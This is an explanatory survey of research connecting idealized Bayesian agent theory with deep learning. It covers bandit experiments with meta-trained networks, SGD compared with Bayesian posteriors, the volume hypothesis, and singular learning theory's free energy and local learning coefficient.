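# Statistical and learning-theoretic links between agent theory and deep learning

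## What agent theory assumes and how neural networks learn

Agent theory is the mathematical study of idealized decision makers. An idealized agent starts with stated beliefs about its surroundings, revises them by the rules of probability, and chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward. Deep learning is the engineering practice behind most current AI systems. Engineers adjust the internal numbers of a large neural network a little at a time until its outputs score well on a training task. Much of the theory about how very capable AI would behave concerns idealized agents, but companies build their systems by training neural networks. Several research programmes try to connect the two. Some compare training with Bayesian inference, or use singular learning theory to rank a network's possible solutions by free energy, a score that combines fit with complexity. Others bound a network's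 errors on new data, prove what a capable agent must contain, train networks on so many tasks that they start to act like Bayesian agents, or give networks a measure of uncertainty about their own rewards.

### Beliefs first, then reward

A slot machine with two levers, which statisticians call a two-armed bandit, is enough to show how the theory works. Each lever pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player knows neither probability and has 20 pulls. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had an ideal player and a trained neural network each play this game, with each reward counting 5% less than one received a pull earlier.

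The ideal player begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before it sees any data. Each hypothesis is a pair of payout rates, one per lever, and the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (Beta(1,1) for each lever). After each pull, the player updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. The new probabilities are the posterior.

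For this bandit, the whole procedure reduces to counting. The player starts each lever with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, then adds the real results as they come. The forecast probability that the next pull wins is the number of wins divided by the total. After three wins in four pulls, it is 4/6, or two thirds. The player needs to remember only four whole numbers, a win count and a loss count for each lever.

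Beliefs alone don't pick a lever. The theory adds an objective, expected reward: the sum of future rewards, averaged over everything that might happen and weighted by the posterior. The complication is that a pull brings information as well as money. Write c for the current counts, c′ for the counts after the next result r, and γ for the discount (0.95 here). The value of pulling lever a is then

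Q(a, c) = Σ over r of P(r | a, c) × [ r + γ × max over b of Q(b, c′) ]

with a value of zero once the pulls run out. Suppose two pulls remain, the left lever has 10 wins and 8 losses, and the right lever is untried. The forecasts are 0.55 for the left and 0.50 for the right, so a player who looked only one pull ahead would go left. Going left twice is worth 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.55, about 1.073. Trying the right lever is worth 0.50 now. If it pays, its forecast rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it; if not, the player goes back to the left lever at 0.55. That comes to 0.50 + 0.95 × (½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55), about 1.078. The untried lever is slightly better, even with only one pull left in which to use what it reveals.

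A player that gets this calculation right at every step is Bayes-optimal, meaning it achieves the best expected result possible under a given prior over environments. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recursion with Gittins indices, a method that gives each lever a single score and pulls the one with the highest score. Gittins's proof that this method is optimal covers an endless run of discounted pulls, so over 20 pulls the indices come very close to the best play but don't match it exactly.

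In theory, the same approach extends to every environment that a computer could simulate. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over computer programs in which a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Marcus Hutter combined this prior with reward maximization and called the resulting agent AIXI. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines it, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, discards those that contradict its history, weights the rest by 2^−ℓ, and plans to the end of its life by alternating averages over what might happen with maxima over what it might do. AIXI cannot be run because it is only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is never a way to confirm that they have settled.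 The strongest approximation Hutter describes learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a tiny version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

An agent that considers every program still depends on its starting beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example that goes back to Jan Leike and Hutter. Under their "dogmatic prior", the agent starts out strongly convinced that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. It therefore never departs from the policy and never finds out that this belief is false. Its behaviour is Bayes-optimal under that prior but can be terrible in the actual world.

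Theorists therefore also measure performance against the true environment, usually by regret, which is the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for that environment. If the levers really pay at rates of 0.7 and 0.4, a player who knew this would expect 14 wins in 20 pulls, and a learner who pulls the worse lever five times has a regret of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Even the Bayes-optimal player cannot avoid some regret, because it has to find out which lever is better. Learning theorists study how fast regret grows with the number of pulls n. If it grows more slowly than n, the loss per pull shrinks towards zero. For bandits, the best possible worst-case guarantee grows like √n. All this assumes that the agent can make up for early mistakes, which is false in environments with traps, states that permanently lower the reward it can attain.

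Most of these guarantees also rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption fails easily, for example if the casino's owner slowly lowers the left lever's rate during the evening. Every hypothesis in the player's prior has constant rates, so all of them are false, and a player using the counting rule will grow steadily more confident about a rate that doesn't exist. AIXI satisfies the assumption for computable environments but is impossible to run, and any agent small enough to run will leave most of the real world out of its hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she and Alex Appel meant their framework, infra-Bayesianism, to deal with this failure in the theory of reinforcement learning.

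### A network and its update rule

A neural network is a chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps that turns an input into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. The bandit network of Mikulik and colleagues had three layers, each 256 units wide. The middle one was an LSTM, which carries a memory from each step to the next. Those widths imply more than half a million parameters, all of which start out random.

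Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on some data. For a forecasting task this is typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

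w ← w − η × ∇L(w)

where w stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. Then it does the same with another batch, often millions of times. Mikulik and colleagues trained their forecasting networks for 10 million steps, using a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

A bandit gives rewards but no correct answers to compare against, so reinforcement learning needs another way to get a slope. In policy gradient methods, the network outputs a probability for each lever, and a lever is drawn at random from those probabilities. If the reward is higher than expected, the update makes that choice more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. Averaged over many games, these updates go in the direction that increases expected reward. Mikulik and colleagues ran this for 100 million steps. The quantity they optimized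 differed slightly from reward, since it included a small term to keep the choices random and another to train the network's own estimate of future reward. Such terms are common in engineering practice, but the ideal player's objective doesn't include them.

Engineers ultimately care about generalization, which is performance on inputs that the training data did not contain. Training loss alone doesn't determine it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the fact that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and still diverge elsewhere. Which of them a network ends up computing depends on its inductive bias, a learner's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. AISI attributes this preference to the optimizer, the architecture, the order of the data and several other design choices. The bandit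 task is a small example. Training games lasted 20 pulls, so a network that played them perfectly but chose only the left lever from pull 21 onwards would have earned the same training score. When Mikulik and colleagues extended the games to 30 pulls, their network kept playing sensibly.

Neural networks can also learn without changing their parameters. The bandit network's parameters stay fixed after training, but it still works out which lever is better in every new game because its memory changes as the results come in. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, do something similar by reading the history in their context window, the text or data that the model takes in at once. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a transformer trained for 200,000 steps on freshly generated problems in which it had to predict a number from a few examples.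 On 1,000 test prompts, with its parameters fixed, its distance from the exact Bayesian predictor averaged below 0.01.

"The network learns like a Bayesian" can mean two different things. One is that SGD finds parameters with roughly the probabilities that a posterior over networks assigns them. The other is that the trained network's memory or context window functions as a posterior over levers. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

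### What nobody writes down

Agent theory starts with a prior and an objective and calculates the agent's behaviour from them. In deep learning, people choose an architecture, data and an update rule, then run training to produce the behaviour, without writing down any beliefs or aims the network ends up with.

| | Ideal bandit player | Trained bandit network |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | Prior and objective | Architecture, training games and update rule |
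| Hypotheses about the levers | All pairs of fixed payout rates | No list exists |
| Prior | Uniform over rates | None in the network; the training program draws uniform rates |
| Memory of past pulls | Four counts | 512 numbers with no labels |
| Aim | Discounted reward, by definition | Whatever the updates left behind |

The row on memory shows how much work the missing labels cause. To look for a posterior inside their network, Mikulik and colleagues had to train another small network to translate between its 512 memory values and the ideal player's counts. A good translation was weaker evidence than the match between the network's play and the ideal player's, because the memory of an untrained network often translated about as well. They suspect that a large random network sends almost every history to its own distinct memory state, so the counts are recoverable whether or not the network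 uses them.

The prior is easier to specify in this experiment than it usually is. The experimenters drew the payout rates themselves, so they knew the network's training distribution and could compute the ideal answer for comparison. For a language model trained on much of the public web, no one has a formula for the distribution of tasks, so there is no exact answer to compare the model with.

Aims are even harder to determine. In training, the update rule uses reward to change the network's parameters, but reward can't distinguish between two policies that earn the same amount. If the left lever had been the better one in every training game, "pull left" and "pull whichever lever gives more reward" would have earned the same, and only the network's inductive bias would have determined which policy it learned.

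### Three questions for any proposed link

A correct theorem about ideal agents may not apply to a trained network at all. Judging how far it applies requires answering three questions.

1. What idealized object does the theorem describe?
2. What assumption ties that object to a trained network?
3. On what system has anyone measured the tie?

The ideal bandit player is Bayes-optimal. In earlier theoretical work, Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued that a network that fully optimizes its score over many randomly drawn games must play the same way. This assumes that the network can represent optimal play and that training gets it there. Mikulik and colleagues state both assumptions and warn that either may fail in more complex cases. They also deliberately caused a failure by giving some networks only a short window of recent steps instead of an LSTM's memory, and performance dropped sharply.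 They trained small recurrent networks on ten forecasting tasks and four bandits, all with 20-step episodes. In the bandit games they plotted, the network's regret was essentially the same as the ideal player's.

That is a strong result on a very small system, but it leaves open what a match in regret proves, and later work on transformers gives reason for caution. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bandits with up to 500 pulls. One variant collected almost the same reward as Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The researchers then sorted the record of past pulls by size of reward. Reordering can't change the posterior, since only the counts and totals for each lever matter, yet the transformer's choice probabilities shifted systematically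 at every length tested. Each test used 5,000 sampled games, enough to detect even a slight shift, so the result rules out an exact Bayesian sampler but gives much less information about how far the transformer is from being one.

Language models often play bandit games greedily, sticking with whichever lever has given the best rewards so far. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on these games can bring their average regret level with that of Thompson sampling, even in games six times longer than those in training. This doesn't show that the models have learned to explore. A player that hardly explores does very well when the first lever it tries happens to be the good one, and an average over many games can hide the games where it wasn't.

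## Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

Researchers can test whether SGD reaches a solution about as often as a Bayesian posterior would select it. They train many copies of the same network, count how often each solution appears, and compare these frequencies with the posterior probabilities. The posterior requires a prior, which the random distribution of the network's starting parameters implicitly defines.

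### The prior inside a random network

Each setting of a network's parameters determines a function from inputs to outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings can give the same function. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. When parameters are drawn at random, some functions turn up more often than others. The probability P(f) that a random draw gives the function f is the network's prior over functions.

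Suppose the training data contain no errors and only functions that fit all of them count. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise

where P(data) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data remove functions but don't reorder the ones that remain, so any preference for functions that generalize well must come from the prior.

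Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this prior on a network small enough to study exhaustively. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. If random parameters produced each function equally often, ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat one. In samples of up to that size, some functions came up many times. Their frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). Since ln 2^128 is about 89, the most common function should appear in about 1.1% of draws, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. Extended to every function, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can test only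 about ten of these, so the rest of the range is extrapolated.

The common functions were all simple. The measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for a string built from a few repeated patterns (128 ones in a row, say) and high for a string of coin flips. An earlier result by Dingle and colleagues about input-output maps in general had led Valle Pérez and colleagues to expect this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b)

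Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The formula resembles Solomonoff's prior over programs, but it is weaker. It sets only an upper limit on the probability of f, so a simple function can also be rare. It also doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, only that a bias must take this form if there is one. The evidence that neural networks have the bias is empirical. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found it when they drew random parameters for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs.

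This simplicity bias helps only when the target function is also simple. The seven-bit network's error on unseen inputs rose with more complex target functions, and it generalized badly on random functions.

### Counting what SGD finds

To get from the prior to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that SGD samples close to uniformly from the parameters that fit the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested a consequence of that assumption. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images from MNIST. They defined a function as the network's string of answers to 100 held-out test images. About 10^30 such functions are compatible with a perfect score on the training images.

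To estimate the probability that SGD finds a given function, they trained the network a million times, each time from new random parameters. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left every training image correctly classified, then recorded the network's 100 answers. Their estimate is the share of runs that ended in that function's string of answers.

Drawing random networks until one happens to fit 10,000 labels is infeasible, so the Bayesian posterior has to be sampled another way. As the layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, its outputs follow a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Bayes' rule then has an exact solution if the labels are treated as numbers and the loss is squared error. Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from this posterior, rounded the outputs to "even" or "odd", and counted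 the strings as before.

The two sets of counts matched closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both, and the two estimates of each one's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

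The agreement across 913 points is somewhat less informative than it looks, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole string is therefore close to the product of the probabilities for the individual images, so if SGD and the posterior misclassify each of the 100 images at similar rates, all the string probabilities will match automatically. The similarity of those rates is still a real finding, since gradient descent need not make mistakes on the same digits as a random network that fits the training data.

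| Data | Network | Training / test inputs | Match with the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | Two layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 / 100 | Close |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Convolutional | 10,000 / 100 | Strong, with a cruder posterior estimate |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM | 45,000 / 50 | Reasonable |
| Ionosphere radar data | Three layers of 256 units | 301 / 50 | Fairly good |
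| MNIST with 20% random labels | Two layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 / 50 | Weak |

SGD and the posterior disagree most clearly in the last row, where a fifth of the training labels were randomized. SGD's test error was 13.4%, and the posterior's was 5.8%. Functions that appeared in both samples covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so SGD found nearly all the functions the posterior favoured, but most of its probability was on other functions.

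Mingard and colleagues explain both the match and the failure by the sizes of regions in parameter space. The posterior probability of a function depends on the volume of parameters that compute it. The probability that SGD finds the function depends on the volume of starting points from which training leads to those parameters. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude between functions, the two probabilities should be correlated. Noisy labels shrink these differences, so the details of the optimizer have more influence. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic.

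Training details such as batch size can matter even with clean labels. Using Adam, a common variant of SGD, Mingard and colleagues got a test error of 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. They call such effects "second order", which is fair compared with the 50% error of random guessing, but a factor of more than two would matter to an engineer. The infinite-width approximation is another weak point. They cite work by Wenzel and others, who sampled Bayesian networks of finite width directly and found larger differences from SGD.

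### Guessing until it fits

If the architecture already favours good solutions, an optimizer with no bias of its own should generalize well. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a guess-and-check procedure that draws parameters uniformly at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. With very small training sets, the resulting networks scored about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization doesn't need gradient descent's own bias. The idea that good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones became known as the volume hypothesis.

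The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that guesses at random gets 16 binary labels right only once in 65,536 tries on average, and each additional example doubles the expected number of tries.

A year later, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. Such large weights make the network's outputs extreme, so once it classifies all 16 images correctly, the loss is nearly zero and the gradient vanishes. SGD then stops with a decision boundary that passes close to the training images. With a standard initialization, SGD reached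 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy didn't change, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved them in almost all cases.

They then varied the network's size. Wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under guess-and-check, so the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Deeper networks generalized worse under guess-and-check and worse or no better under SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, because they trained on at most a few dozen examples and deep networks do very well with plenty of data.

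Mingard's experiments used 10,000 examples, and the match with the posterior became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000. Training set size may therefore explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) supports this with a sampling method from physics, which estimates how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy without relying on random draws to fit the training data perfectly. Across several architectures and datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling shrank as the amount of training data grew. The experiments used binary networks, whose weights take only two values, so the result may not fully carry over to ordinary networks.

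There is now also a proof that random fitting can work. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose parameters come uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit n training examples. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. Someone can build that small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and even after small changes to the weights the copies still compute nearly the same function. Together these copies fill so much volume that, given enough data, they outweigh the fitting networks that generalize badly. The chance of a wrong output on a new input is then at most about

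w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithms. For a network of width 10 and depth 2 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters. The random fit pays mostly for the complexity of the explanation and only partly for the size of the network. But 200,000 is still far more than the 16 examples of the guess-and-check experiments, or even Mingard's 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. It extends to corrupted labels, with an error that grows roughly like W times the corrupted fraction. At a width of 1,000 and 20% corruption that bound is far above 1, which makes it empty in the one case where Mingard and colleagues saw the match break down.

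The theorem is about random sampling and leaves open whether SGD behaves similarly. For large networks, the volumes are hard to measure directly. The usual method starts at a solution, moves away in random directions and records how far it gets before the loss rises. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), this method misses any part of the region that a straight line from the solution can't reach, and a few flat directions can make a small region look large. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, still describe the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

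### A steady state, if it exists

Another line of work derives the Bayesian behaviour from the update rule. SGD's small random batches make its steps noisy, so a network that trains for long enough keeps moving around a good solution instead of settling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that if this noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, SGD would follow a known physical process whose long-run distribution is a posterior with a temperature set by the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses a similar idea to turn SGD with a constant step size into a practical sampler. That analysis treats the loss around a solution as a smooth bowl, but in neural networks the bottom is usually flat in many directions because many parameter settings compute the same function.

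Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop the bowl. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle keeps getting stuck in side passages and spreads more slowly than it would in open water. How freely it spreads around a solution is summed up in one number, D. This number depends on the local learning coefficient, a measure of how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. It also depends on a length scale ξ that sets how coarsely one looks at the surface. If the process settles, the long-run probability of finding the network at parameters w is

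p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D)

where L is the average loss on m training examples and the friction constant is 1. The probability of the data given w is proportional to exp(−m L(w)), so raising p(w) to the power mD and multiplying by a prior gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. Statisticians call such a change of power tempering. It sharpens or flattens a distribution without changing which parameters rank highest.

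The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and a D that stays roughly constant over the region in question. It covers plain SGD, not Adam. To test it, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of artificial points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with an approximate posterior. SGD on its own favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. This match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they chose ξ by checking which value made the theory's distribution fit SGD's. They used their larger models, including language models of up to 33 million parameters, only to test how far the weights drift over time, which the theory fitted well.

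Hennick and De Baerdemacker's ICLR 2026 abstract says that the result holds for SGD's local steady state "(if it exists)". They acknowledge that label noise could keep the parameters circulating forever, in which case there would be no steady state, and they leave the time needed to reach one to future work. In their fit for the image network ResNet18, the distance travelled grows like t^0.004, so ten times as many steps take the weights only about 1% further. With so little movement, it is hard to be confident that the network explores its surroundings thoroughly enough for its position to stop depending on where it entered.

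For the same reason, the steady state is a doubtful explanation of Mingard's results, although Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer it as one. Most of the MNIST runs stopped at the first pass with no training errors, long before any equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues had warned that analogies with equilibrium physics may hold only on prohibitively long timescales. They preferred a comparison with evolution, in which a search tends to reach the most common structures first because there are so many of them. On that account, SGD looks Bayesian without reaching a steady state because large regions are easy to find.

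### How far to trust the approximation

The evidence supports using a posterior over functions as a first estimate of what training will produce when labels are clean, data are plentiful and the candidate functions differ enormously in prior probability. This estimate is more accurate than one that treats every function that fits the training data as equally likely. In Mingard's main experiment, more than half of the 10^30 such functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, so weighting them equally would predict about 50 errors instead of fewer than two.

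The estimate is much less reliable for anything finer. It doesn't predict the effect of batch size or the gain from width, and with a fifth of the labels wrong it missed most of the functions SGD found. A million training runs are also too few to measure how often SGD reaches a function with a posterior probability of one in a billion, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that the pattern continues in that range. In these experiments, two networks count as the same function if they give the same 100 answers, however differently they behave on other inputs.

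The setup also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly. A model that predicts the next word of ordinary text can't do that, because the preceding words usually allow several continuations.

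## Singular learning theory: how the geometry of the loss selects solutions

The comparisons between SGD and the posterior depended on networks that fit their training data perfectly, and on volumes that are hard to measure in a large network. Singular learning theory (SLT) also handles imperfect fits. It ranks regions of parameter space by weighing the lowest loss in each region against how quickly the volume of parameters within some tolerance of that loss shrinks as the tolerance decreases. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT over more than two decades, and most of its results concern Bayesian posteriors. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the research organisation Timaeus, and his colleagues have applied it to neural networks, partly in the hope of making AI systems safer.

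### Why counting parameters fails

A network with two parameters that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ gives the same output if w₁ is doubled and w₂ is halved, so no amount of data can determine the two weights separately. The layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way. This redundancy appears in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. If the predictions have normal noise of variance 1 and the average squared input is 1, the matrix has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and w₁w₂ in the other two places. Its determinant is w₂²w₁² − (w₁w₂)², which is zero for all weights, so the matrix has no inverse.

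A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise it is singular, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes neural networks as prime examples. In the AXRP episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that rescaling symmetries like the one above are the boring part, since every ReLU network has them. The interesting part is that solutions which work differently can leave different numbers of parameters free. If the loss looks like a sum of ten squares around one solution and a sum of eight around another, the parameters can move in two more directions around the second without changing the loss.

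Classical theory assumes a regular model, in which the loss around the best parameters is shaped like a bowl. With n training examples, the posterior narrows to a width of about 1/√n in each of the d parameter directions, so its volume is about n^(−d/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. For a network with a million parameters, the penalty is 500,000 log n at every solution, so it does not favor one solution over another.

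The classical formula also includes a term for the curvature of the bowl, ½ log det H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a singular model some directions are flat, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm diverges to minus infinity. Earlier researchers knew that neural networks have flat directions, and some used the formula anyway. Lau and colleagues argue that the formula is valid only for a very benign kind of flatness.

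### How fast the volume shrinks

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from measuring volume directly. Take a local minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the solution tolerates many changes to its parameters. When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the tolerance halves.

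Suppose the true output in the two-weight network is always zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes. Compare it with the bowl w₁² + w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1:

| Tolerance ε | Share of the square where w₁² + w₂² < ε | Share of the square where w₁²w₂² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller cuts the bowl's share by a factor of 100, but cuts the share for the loss w₁²w₂² by a factor of only about 6. The bowl has λ = 1, which is d/2 as in the classical theory, while w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The smaller λ alone would cut the share for w₁²w₂² by a factor of 10, and the logarithmic factor accounts for the difference.

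To calculate λ in general, one changes coordinates so that the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and the volume element becomes a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that reach it. The loss w₁²w₂² already has this form, with each k equal to 1 and each h equal to 0, so λ = 1/2. The bowl needs polar coordinates, in which the loss is r² and the volume element is r, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates exists, but finding it for a realistic network is so hard that exact values of λ are known for only a few families of models.

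### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalization, so the posterior prefers the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved that, as n grows,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them at the region's best point, so nL is the total loss. The second term penalizes regions where few parameters come close to that best loss. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on parameters whose average loss is within about 1/n of the best. By the volume law with ε = 1/n, these parameters occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The approximation leaves out a term of −(m − 1) log log n and others that stay bounded as n grows, including the influence of the prior.

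The proof assumes that the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the parameters. It also assumes a technical condition called relatively finite variance, which holds automatically under realizability. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

The formula leads to sudden changes of preference. Suppose solution A is simple and slightly inaccurate, while solution B has an average loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 5. The difference in free energy is

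F(A) − F(B) = 0.01 n − 5 log n

With 1,000 examples this is 10 − 34.5 = −24.5, so the posterior favours A by a factor of about 45 billion. The two solutions tie when n / log n = 5/0.01 = 500, at n ≈ 4,170. With 10,000 examples the difference is 100 − 46 = 54, and the posterior overwhelmingly favours B. Most of this switch, called a Bayesian phase transition, happens in a narrow range, with the odds going from ten to one for A at about 3,900 examples to ten to one for B at about 4,430.

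If the two losses are equal, only the second term differs, and the posterior gives more weight to the solution with the lower LLC when n is large. Watanabe's theory therefore implies a form of Occam's razor for solutions within a single network.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Since exact values are rarely available, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by shaking a trained network and recording how much its loss rises. Starting from the trained parameters w*, their sampler takes a small step down the slope of the loss on a random batch, adds a pull back towards w* and adds random noise. The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and after enough steps its positions approximate draws from a tempered posterior around w*. The estimate is

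λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*)

For example, with a million training examples, n / log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, each of the d directions contributes 1/2 to the estimate, which gives the classical d/2, while flat directions contribute less.

The main errors come from the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. If the pull towards w* is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss around w*. If the sampler finds a place with lower loss than w*, the estimate can even be negative, though the true LLC cannot be. Lau and colleagues got a few negative estimates in their image experiments and removed them by hand. *Using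 physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. Lau and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that the coefficient in their sampler's free energy equals the true LLC, under conditions on the strength of the pull that nobody has yet worked out.

The best check on estimates of the learning coefficient uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps. These networks can compute only what a single matrix computes, but their loss surfaces are complicated, and Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and their estimates stayed close to the exact values throughout. They had to retune the sampler for each size, and at the largest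 size they ran 50,000 sampling steps on each of 54 networks.

For ResNet18, the true LLC is unknown, so only comparisons between estimates are meaningful. Lau and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries part of each update over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The LLC estimates therefore reflect something like the batch-size effect that Mingard and colleagues found, which the prior over functions doesn't predict. But the LLC is estimated after training, and the formula doesn't explain why smaller batches lead SGD to simpler solutions.

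### Pentagons, hexagons and a predicted switch

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the critical sample size on a network small enough to calculate the theory's numerical predictions. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It represents inputs as arrows in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of these arrows form a regular polygon, such as a hexagon that represents all six inputs or a pentagon that neglects one.

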